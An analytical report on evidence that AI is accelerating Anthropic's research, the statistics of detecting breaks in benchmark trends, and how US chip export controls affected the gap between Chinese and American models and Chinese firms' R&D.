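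METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up is subjective and applies to October 2026, and Anthropic's own staff do not agree on the share. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If so, AI may explain why Anthropic was still improving so quickly a year later, but not why the speed-up began.

Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers vary enormously:

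- In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.
- Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents must therefore have at least doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.
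- In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent thought that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and had tripled their speed. METR suspects that even these figures may be too high.

Greenblatt's formula for software progress can be used to compare these figures with METR's conclusion. If AI caused 80% of a speed-up from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone raised the pace to 1.72. If algorithms account for 53% of all progress and research compute grew no faster than before, doubling research labour would raise the overall pace to only about 1.25. To reach 1.72, AI would have to provide the equivalent of nearly five times as much labour.

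The Slack poll results are higher than that figure, the survey result is much lower, and Kwa's minimum of two is consistent with it. Faster growth in research compute could explain the difference, so Tadepalli's objection carries weight. If AI's share is below half, AI alone would have raised the pace to less than 1.45 times its earlier rate. The formula is crude, but it suggests that METR's 80% requires either an unusually large boost to researchers or a generous view of which gains count as AI's.

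METR had better evidence than these surveys, but outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic redacted intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying the material could help other developers speed up. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful to outsiders because they would show whether Anthropic's methods had started improving faster.

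Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. If it had moved compute towards capabilities, its models could have improved faster without any help from AI. METR had reached no conclusion on this when the check ended.

There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for reasons to report one. Anthropic's own figures are similar. Its public risk report in August put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two, and Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*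 (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

### The Mythos Preview jump

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, the model scored roughly 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the old pace, that gain would have taken about six months.

Anthropic fitted one line to the models before a break and another to those after it, then tried different dates for the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second line was fitted to so few models that moving its start by one release more than doubled the apparent speed-up.

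Such a jump can be a one-off gain or the start of a faster trend, and early scores don't distinguish the two. Suppose a developer has been gaining 15 points a year. The table shows its total gain from the start of the change if it makes a single extra jump of 5 points, and if its pace doubles:

| Time since the change | One-off jump | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7.5 | 5 |
| 4 months | 10 | 10 |
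| 1 year | 20 | 30 |
| 2 years | 35 | 60 |

After four months the two cases look identical. The difference takes about nine months to exceed 6.5 points, the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5. Dividing the gain by the time elapsed would make the one-off jump appear to triple the pace after two months, but raise it by only a third after a year.

When Mythos Preview was new, Todd listed several possible explanations besides a fluke or catching up, including that AI had begun to speed up research and that models were acquiring more general skill at working as agents, which could bring further gains. Anthropic might also have made an unusually large, one-time increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. By the rough conversion of 4.5 points per doubling, five times the training compute would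 add about 10 points, more than the entire jump. However, price is a poor guide to training compute, and Kaplan's warning that outsiders have tended to overestimate Anthropic's compute also applies.

METR's finding on compute doesn't fully rule this out. Training compute can grow at its usual rate over a year and still rise sharply for one model, if the developer uses less compute on the models before and after it.

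The models that came after Mythos are better evidence. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that Anthropic's newer internal models do not. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. If Mythos had been a one-off jump, later models should have pulled the estimate down towards 1. A lasting change in Anthropic's pace therefore looks more likely, although its size is uncertain and outsiders cannot test the unreleased models.

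### Policy events dated near a break

A simple before-and-after comparison of the best scores can wrongly attribute a speed-up to an event that happened around the same time. The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, between the fitted break in the ECI and the release of o1-preview, so such a comparison would suggest that the Act doubled the pace of AI progress. It would also suggest that the US fee on H-1B visas, introduced in September 2025, doubled Anthropic's pace.

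A speed-up with another cause can also hide an event's real effect. Suppose the pace would have risen from 8 to 18 points a year without a law, and the law cut it to 16. An analyst would see progress speed up by 8 points a year and might conclude that the law had not slowed it. Adding a separate break in the trend for reasoning models helps only if the date of that break is known and is well away from the law's. Estimates of the 2024 break's date range from April to October, and the change may have been gradual. Analysts therefore cannot detect a moderate effect of any event in that period from the frontier's scores alone.

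Comparing affected and unaffected developers works better if a new technique reaches both at the same time, but reasoning models reached American and Chinese developers months apart. In Epoch AI's table, the best American model was 7 points ahead of the best Chinese one just before the release of o1-preview in September 2024. The lead was 13 points when OpenAI released the full o1 in December, and DeepSeek-R1 cut it to 3 points in January 2025. Anyone using this lead to judge a chip rule from the autumn of 2024 would have concluded in December that the rule was working and in January that it had failed.

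An analyst could compare reasoning models only with other reasoning models, and older types only with each other. That removes the swing, but it also removes part of the rule's effect if a chip shortage delayed the first Chinese reasoning models.

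## US chip export controls and the gap between Chinese and American models

Estimates during 2026 put the best Chinese models about two to eight months behind the best American ones. US export controls probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat by making training chips scarcer in China. But nobody has shown how much of the gap the controls caused, and comparing Chinese models with American ones can't determine that.

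### The rules and their reversals

The controls on AI chips grew out of an older effort to keep advanced chipmaking tools out of China. From 2018 the US pressed the Netherlands to block sales of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. AI Frontiers reports that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would otherwise have received its first one in 2019. The rules on AI chips followed:

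| Date | What the US did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and much chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which calculate as fast but exchange data more slowly |
| October 2023 | Barred the A800 and H800 too | Nvidia designed the H20, with about 15% of the H100's computing speed |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Chinese chipmakers found it harder to build AI chips, but the H20 stayed legal |
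| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Announced that it would allow the H200, a much faster chip, for 25% of the revenue | Officials began to approve licences |
| January 2026 | Moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review | Few chips arrived before August |

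The reversal of December 2025 led to far more approvals than shipments. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, describes licensing records that a House committee released in November. The records, dated May 11, 2026, show that companies had applied to sell China 3.4 million chips and that officials had approved more than 879,000 from Nvidia and AMD. The records mark these approved transactions "Approved, not shipped".

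Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of the licences, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, but most of their allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping again. Its sales of these chips to China were $2.4 billion in the latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At roughly $27,000 a chip, that would be about 90,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved.

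### From a chip rule to a benchmark score

A chip rule affects a benchmark score through several steps, and developers can soften the blow at most of them.

To affect the gap, export controls first have to cut China's supply of useful chips. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling. Chinese developers therefore lost little training capacity until October 2023. After that they could buy the H20, which is much better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. China imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024, according to AI Frontiers. If all were H20s, their combined computing speed was equal to that of about 150,000 H100s.

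Stockpiles delay the effect of export controls. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days of continuous use. V3 came out in December 2024, fourteen months after the US banned the H800, so its score partly reflects the chips DeepSeek could buy in 2023.

Smuggling adds chips that don't appear in any official figure. In the largest known case, a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC before the end of 2024. That is ten times the number of AI chips the US commerce secretary expected Huawei to make in 2025.

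Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. Export rules mainly govern where a chip goes, so an engineer in Beijing can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia. ByteDance and Tencent will presumably use most of their H200s this way.

Finally, a developer short of chips can turn customers away to keep its next model on schedule, or cut experiments, which sets back later models. DeepSeek restricted access to its online service after releasing R1, probably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Halving the compute behind a model would set it back by roughly four months of progress, but stockpiling, smuggling and renting chips all reduce the loss from a chip rule.

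### How many months behind?

Measuring a gap in months requires choosing two dates to compare. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day a developer publishes a model's weights to the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched or beat its score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

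Dating open-weight models by the release of their weights makes sense, but it exaggerates the Chinese delay. Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published that day. Counting from that date cuts the lag at release from 64 days to 52. The same correction cuts the lag of its predecessor, Kimi K3, from 95 days to 84.

The gap also widens and narrows as new models are released. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that on a separate index from Artificial Analysis, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 12 points before K3.1 Pro and by 3 afterwards. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind by early December, about four times the gap in late October.

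The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer lags. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on benchmarks from five domains, including two non-public benchmarks. It estimated each model's ability much as Epoch AI does for its index, but with the same slope for every task. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek's. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the lag appeared to be only two months, but DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand.

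The Decoder cautions that the agency probably has a political agenda, but Epoch AI's index supports the agency's estimate. The index scores DeepSeek's April model at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether the tests are public or private. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, placed its GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 42% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, on which the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. Developers can train on public tests or similar material, so estimates of three or four months are probably too low for work that the public tests don't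 cover.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and all leading models, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
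| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1 and proprietary models, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models, December 2026 | 93 days |

These figures don't show a clear trend since early 2025. In May 2026, The Decoder quoted the government's finding that the gap was widening. Two months later, after Kimi K3, Axios suggested that an American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found the model well behind in hacking. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

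Gaps in other units are harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026), but converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast the scores were rising. Even Epoch AI's points don't convert neatly. Its four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points, which would take seven months at 14 points a year, probably because the frontier moves in jumps. If the best American score rises from 142 to 150 in one day, a Chinese model that scores 143 the next day is seven points behind but only one day late.

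### Open-weight is not the same as Chinese

The leading closed models are American and most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so it is easy to confuse the gap between Chinese and American models with the gap between open-weight and closed models. The two gaps used to differ more. In July 2024, one of the best open-weight models was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka places 71 days behind the leading closed models. Meta is an American company, so export controls did not cause that delay.

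Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, is a more recent example. It was 175 days behind the proprietary frontier, although Amazon can buy any chip it wants. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Ergo. Companies that give their models away may spend less on them or hold back their best work, and Chinese developers might trail somewhat for the same reasons even with unrestricted access to chips.

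An analyst estimating the effect of the controls should therefore compare Chinese and American models, including both open and closed models from each country. Epoch AI's comparison does this, and includes closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

### Did the controls slow China, help it or do little?

Chinese developers have complained of a slowdown. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute support him. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and leading open-weight models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot took between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ over the following year. OpenAI had used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which it finished training before the first controls. The later Chinese training runs were therefore at most about 40% larger than DeepSeek-V3's,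 while the largest runs worldwide were growing about fivefold a year.

That could partly be a choice, because customers want open-weight models they can afford to run. Qwen3-Max may also have used three times as much as the others, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative.

People who think scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient can cite the same figures. The best Chinese score rose from 133 to 145 during that year, even though training runs barely grew. DeepSeek had written its own code to work around the H800's slow chip-to-chip links, and V3 used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. An updated V3 scored 136.5 in March 2025. The beta version of xAI's Grok 3 scored 138.7 with about 100 times as much training compute. At 4.5 points per doubling of compute, Grok 3 should have led by about 30 points instead of 2.2.

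DeepSeek is efficient, but xAI may also have used more compute than it needed. OpenAI faced no export controls, and its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, trained with 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, scored 139.6 in August 2025. Seven months earlier, DeepSeek-R1 had scored 139.3 with 4.0 × 10²⁴. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored higher than both in July 2025, reaching 145.3 with 4.8 × 10²⁴, although its uncertainty interval overlaps with that of OpenAI's model. Efficient methods save every developer money, so DeepSeek had good reason to look for them even without the controls. The controls sped up Chinese progress only if the extra efficiency they caused outweighed the loss of chips, and no study has shown that it did.

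R1's small lag is weak evidence for any view of the controls. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, attributes the small lag to DeepSeek switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. SemiAnalysis found that a month before R1, DeepSeek-V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old, with a composite score of 94.1 against 95.5. DeepSeek closed most of the remaining gap by adopting a new technique, which may have had nothing to do with chips.

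The third view is that the controls had little effect on Chinese models. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking without seriously slowing improvements in model quality. It also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused. If that's right, the country as a whole was not short of chips, though idle chips in a badly run state data centre don't help DeepSeek. Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial score for Kimi K3 fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. But that line starts after the first controls, so it would be just as straight if they had slowed Chinese progress from the start.

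A modest slowdown seems the most likely of the three. The controls reduced the supply of training chips, more compute generally raises scores, and the only evidence that scarcity led to enough efficiency gains to offset the loss is a few efficient models. But this evidence can't distinguish a 3% slowdown from a 30% one.

### The April 2026 conference study

*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper from April 2026, directly studies the effect of the controls on benchmark results. Its one-sentence published summary reports that performance gains followed successive phases of restrictions on Nvidia's chips, and proposes tests of how developers adapted.

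The summary gives no data, comparison group or effect size, and doesn't specify whose performance improved. Benchmark scores rose throughout the period, so we would expect gains after each phase even if the rules did nothing or slowed progress. To show that the restrictions spurred progress, a study would need to find that the gains after the rules were larger than the gains after other dates, and larger than those of developers the rules did not affect.

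Comparing a model's release date with the date of an export rule can be misleading. DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the rule of December 2, 2024, but the training run took about two months, so DeepSeek must have started it before the rule was issued.

### American models as a comparison group

American developers are a natural but imperfect comparison group. They could buy any chip throughout, but progress by American and Chinese developers helps the other group.

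Chinese developers learn from American models, sometimes by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, argues that much of China's apparent progress depends on such copying. It says Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers. Moonshot has replied that Kimi K3's gains came mainly from its own changes to the model's design, though both the company and the committees have an obvious interest in their accounts.

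Events in the autumn of 2026 offer a rough test of whether Chinese progress depends on distilling American models. American developers tightened their defences against distillation, and for more than two months Chinese companies released no new flagship models. Many people took the pause as proof that Chinese progress depended on copying. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers a clear counterexample. The release shows that one Chinese developer could still improve after the defences were tightened, though other developers might not have been able to. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from answers that Moonshot might have collected from American models earlier.

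Chinese and American labs can learn from each other, and American developers could use what DeepSeek published with R1. If the controls did push DeepSeek towards better methods, some of the benefit went to its American competitors, and a comparison of Chinese and American models would not show that benefit.

The controls may have given American developers more chips. Under the rule of January 2026, exporters had to show that sales to China would not reduce the supply for American customers. Officials evidently thought the two groups were competing for the same chips. If so, banning sales to China sped up American developers a little, and the gap between the countries would overstate how much Chinese developers slowed down. Copying would have the opposite effect, and we can't assume the two errors cancel out.

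Secrecy makes it even harder to tell how much the controls affected each company. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can estimate the compute used in the final training run from the model's size and the amount of training text. They can't see the developer's experiments or any chips it rented abroad or bought from smugglers. American companies also hide a lot, and Epoch AI lists the training compute of most recent American models as unknown.

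### What a 10% slowdown would look like

If the October 2023 rule slowed Chinese developers' progress by 10%, they would have made only 33.8 months' worth of progress in the 37.6 months from October 17, 2023 to December 5, 2026. That would leave them 3.8 months behind where they would have been without the rule. If they had also started level with American developers and copied nothing, the gap between the countries would be 3.8 months too.

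Raschka's figure for December 2026 is 93 days, or 3.1 months, and Epoch AI's for open-weight models earlier in the year is four months. It's tempting to conclude that the controls slowed China by about 10%. But the same gap could have come about in many other ways, because it depends on three unknown numbers:

gap now = gap at the start + loss from the controls − ground regained by copying and other catching up

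The table gives four combinations, in months. Three assume a ten-month gap in October 2023, which is within the range Epoch AI has measured.

| Gap at the start | Effect of the controls | Ground regained | Gap in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% slower: 3.8 lost | 0 | 3.8 |
| 10 | None | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 20% slower: 7.5 lost | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 10% faster: 3.8 gained | 2.4 | 3.8 |

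The first row is the least realistic, because Chinese models were already well behind in 2023. The other three rows cover no effect, a large slowdown and a speed-up, and they all end with the same gap.

Copying also keeps the gap from growing steadily. A developer that is far behind has a lot to copy, and one that has nearly caught up has little. If a 10% slowdown costs 0.1 months of progress each month, and copying closes 5% of the existing gap each month, then two countries that start level will drift apart like this:

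gap = (0.1 ÷ 0.05) × (1 − e^(−0.05 × months))

After 37.6 months the gap is 1.7 months instead of 3.8, and it cannot exceed two months however long the controls last. A small, stable gap may therefore show only that copying is easy.

### Why reversals make a better test

We can learn more from lifting an export control than from introducing it, because the first controls came before any Chinese model had a score on Epoch AI's scale. By the time US officials approved H200 exports to China, there were two and a half years of Chinese scores to compare against.

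Reversals also help to rule out other causes. If Chinese developers slow down under a rule, speed up when it ends and slow down again when it returns, another cause would have to change direction on the same dates to explain the pattern. The effect of lifting a ban should also appear sooner than the effect of imposing one, because developers can keep using old chips for a year after a ban but can use new chips as soon as they install them.

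The timing of the H200 approvals probably depended less on AI progress than the timing of the April 2025 rule on the H20 did. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals, which suggests that politics and commerce affected the timing more than the latest Chinese benchmark scores did.

If the controls slowed Chinese progress, it should speed up once the chips arrive, whereas it should not change if the controls had little effect. The claim that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient is harder to test this way. Plentiful chips would remove the pressure to economise, but developers would keep the methods they had already found, so their scores might rise for a while even if scarcity had helped them.

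Unfortunately, the actual reversals have been short or slow. The H20 ban of 2025 lasted about three months. A 10% slowdown over that period would set progress back by nine days, or about 0.35 points on Epoch AI's scale, which is too little to detect. For the H200, the approval date is the wrong one to use, because it would make Kimi K3, from July 2026, look like a result of the new chips when hardly any had reached China. K3.1 Pro came out only two months after the first known deliveries, and those went to other companies.

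The deliveries since August could still matter. Roughly 90,000 H200s have the computing speed of 600,000 H20s, more than half of what China legally imported in 2024. Models trained on the H200s will probably appear in 2027, though Nvidia's halt and the limits on bringing the chips into mainland China could make any effect harder to detect.

Comparing Chinese developers with each other would avoid some of the problems of comparing them with American ones. EconoTimes lists approvals for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips each, and for Baidu to buy 43,000. It lists none for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Z.ai is also on the US government's Entity List, a trade blacklist, so it is unlikely to get a licence. Companies with and without approvals can all learn from American models, so copying should affect the two groups more equally than it affects Chinese and American developers.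 But Alibaba and Tencent rent out computing power and have invested in Moonshot, so some of the new chips could be used to train models from the group without approvals.

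## How export controls changed research and development in Chinese firms and developer communities

Comparing Chinese developers with each other still leaves only a handful of companies, but export controls also affect thousands of other Chinese firms, which publish accounts, apply for patents and import goods through customs. Economists therefore mostly study these firms' finances, patents and imports, which are intermediate outcomes between a rule and the quality of an AI model. Other things being equal, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of firms, so an average over 10,000 firms is about 32 times as precise as an average over ten developers. Many of the records also start years before the rules.

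The studies suggest that export controls push Chinese firms to do more research and buy more from each other. None of them measures whether AI models got better or worse as a result.

### A rule from 2007

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study, though it examines a rule that predates modern AI. In June 2007 the US began to require licences for certain civilian products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they would be used for military purposes in China. The study makes use of how officials chose those products. A draft from July 2006 covered 77 product categories. Officials then reviewed each product's military value, how much of it American companies exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They kept 59 categories and dropped 18.

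The economists compared firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported one of the 18 but none of the 59. They followed about 10,000 manufacturers up to 2013 and estimated:

outcome = β × affected × after + firm + county and year + earlier traits × year

"Affected" is 1 for importers of controlled goods, "after" is 1 from 2007 on, and β is the effect of the rule. The firm term removes lasting differences between companies, and the county term removes the effects of local booms. The last term allows firms that were already growing or patenting quickly to follow a separate path over time.

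| Outcome | Share of firms with any before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the US | 27% | −18.2 points | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 points | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
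| Other patent applications | 12% | +2.9 points | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | 14% | +2.3 points | +30.4% |

The event study measures each year against 2006. Before the rule, the two groups' research and patenting moved in parallel. The share of affected firms doing R&D jumped within two years, and their patenting stayed higher through 2013, when the data end. Private companies account for most of the response. Affected firms did this extra research even though their sales were down 3.4% and their capital was down 5.7%.

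These percentages correspond to small absolute increases. Most firms had no patents in a given year, so the economists used a transformation that works like a logarithm but can handle zeros. At the baseline this transformation implies, a 41.3% increase takes a firm from 0.24 applications a year to 0.34, or one extra application every ten years. For patents related to the controlled goods, the increase is one extra application every 38 years.

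Much of the increase in R&D spending may also come from firms that had previously reported none. Before the rule, average spending across all firms was 2.43 on the transformed scale, and 32% of firms reported any, so the average among those firms was 2.43 ÷ 0.32, or 7.6. If the additional 3.6% of firms that started reporting R&D spent that much, they would account for 0.036 × 7.6, or 0.27, of the total effect of 0.395. That is about two-thirds, though new spenders probably spend less than established ones.

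The R&D result is also less robust than the patent results. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, but the increases in every measure of patenting were. With a version of synthetic control, which required a much smaller sample, the increase in R&D spending was significant again, but the increase in total patents was not. Patents related to the controlled goods increased significantly in both checks.

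Chinese companies that supplied the affected firms seem to have responded even more strongly. Their patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361%, from about 0.02 a year to 0.09, while their other patents barely changed. But the tax records that identify suppliers start in 2014, seven years after the rule, so the economists had to assume that these companies had been suppliers all along. A company that invented a substitute for an American product was more likely to be a supplier in 2014 than one that tried and failed, so the figure may be too high.

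*How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) presents this research as a warning that today's controls could spur the breakthroughs they are meant to prevent. That claim goes further than the data, because one more patent application per firm every ten years may not involve a breakthrough, and machine parts are easier to replace than the most advanced chips.

### Companies on the Entity List

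The Entity List names particular companies, and exporters need a licence to sell them almost anything that US export rules cover, which officials usually refuse to grant. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms and institutions on the list, those with enough financial data, with similar unlisted firms. On average over the five years after listing, revenue was 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, total assets 36% lower and employment 33% lower. The loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure is based on the few firms that the US listed before 2020.

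Solvency did not change significantly, so listed firms apparently shrank without going bankrupt. But the study includes only firms that kept reporting for at least three years after listing, which excludes any that collapsed sooner.

The 58% loss of revenue is far larger than the 3.4% fall in sales after the 2007 rule, most likely because that rule restricted a few products, while the Entity List cuts a company off from nearly all American technology. A listing may also scare off customers. Chip controls fall between the two, since they cover few products but include one that AI developers can't easily replace.

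The loss of revenue makes a research boom at listed firms harder to believe. A company that spent 49% more on research while its revenue fell 58% would have to raise research from, say, 5% of revenue to nearly 18%. The money for that could come from state subsidies but not from ordinary customers.

Studies disagree about how listing affects firms' research. Albertson and colleagues cite four papers that found more innovation, more patents or higher R&D intensity after listing, whereas *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026) treats listing as an obstacle to research. The choice of measure could explain part of the disagreement. R&D intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so if sales fall by 58% and research spending stays the same, intensity more than doubles.

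Timing may also explain some of it. The listed firms' intangible assets, which include patents and licences, fell sharply and then partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years. Albertson and colleagues suggest that new patents drove the recovery, but they did not measure innovation and say that their results don't settle that debate.

### Replacing American suppliers

Export controls hurt research less when firms can find what they need elsewhere. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han et al., 2024), a New York Fed study, tracked the suppliers and customers of companies on the Entity List and two similar lists. The listed Chinese companies lost American suppliers but added enough Chinese ones to keep their total number of suppliers about the same. Their existing suppliers in other countries also earned more. However, a count of suppliers doesn't measure quality, and the new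 Chinese suppliers' products may be worse.

American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods. Because of this spillover, some of the unlisted firms that Albertson and colleagues used for comparison may also have lost suppliers, in which case listing did more damage than they estimated.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the EU's Joint Research Centre, examines chip-industry trade using monthly exports of 32 types of product between 2017 and 2024. It compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled chip-industry products to China. US chip exports to China fell by 21.6% in the study's preferred estimate, which is only weakly statistically significant, and by 36% in another.

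Those figures probably understate the loss of AI chips, because trade categories group Nvidia's best products with ordinary chips that the US never restricted. Nvidia's chips are also made in Taiwan, so shipments to China may not count as American exports. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by 25.8%.

Meanwhile, other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11 billion a year. Sales from the EU more than doubled. The increase was small at first but became much larger after about eight months. Some of it was probably stockpiling, because the Netherlands and Japan were preparing their own controls in 2023.

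This result seems to contradict the study of the 2007 rule, in which other countries' products did not make up for the lost American ones. But in 2023 China was building many new chip plants, and European and Japanese companies made much of the equipment those plants needed. Chinese firms looked for substitutes in both cases, and found more when foreign competitors had a similar product and those competitors' governments still allowed its sale.

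The controls also cost American companies money that could have paid for research. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that suppliers of listed Chinese firms lost $130 billion in market value and that their revenue fell by 8.6%. Their capital spending did not fall significantly, but the study doesn't report research budgets. In a reply to one of the economists, CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* argues that lost profits matter less than American firms' position relative to foreign competitors. But American losses still matter for the overall pace of AI progress, even if China loses more.

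### Activity on GitHub

GitHub, a website for sharing code, records changes in developers' activity much faster than company accounts record changes in firms. Developers who want to build on a GitHub project usually start by making their own copy, called a fork. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted weekly forks in the five weeks before and after four US policy events. Three were the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the fourth was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidises American chipmaking.

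They compared each week with the last week before the event. Across the four events, forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week in activity they associate with China, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects, and by 0.012 in activity they associate with the US.

GitHub's event records don't show where a user lives, so Jin and colleagues guessed from the time of day. They attributed forks made in the first 18 hours of the day (hours 0 to 17) to China and those made in the last six to the US. If the same total increase in forks had been spread evenly over the day, this rule would have given China 0.116 and the US 0.039, a threefold difference without any Chinese response.

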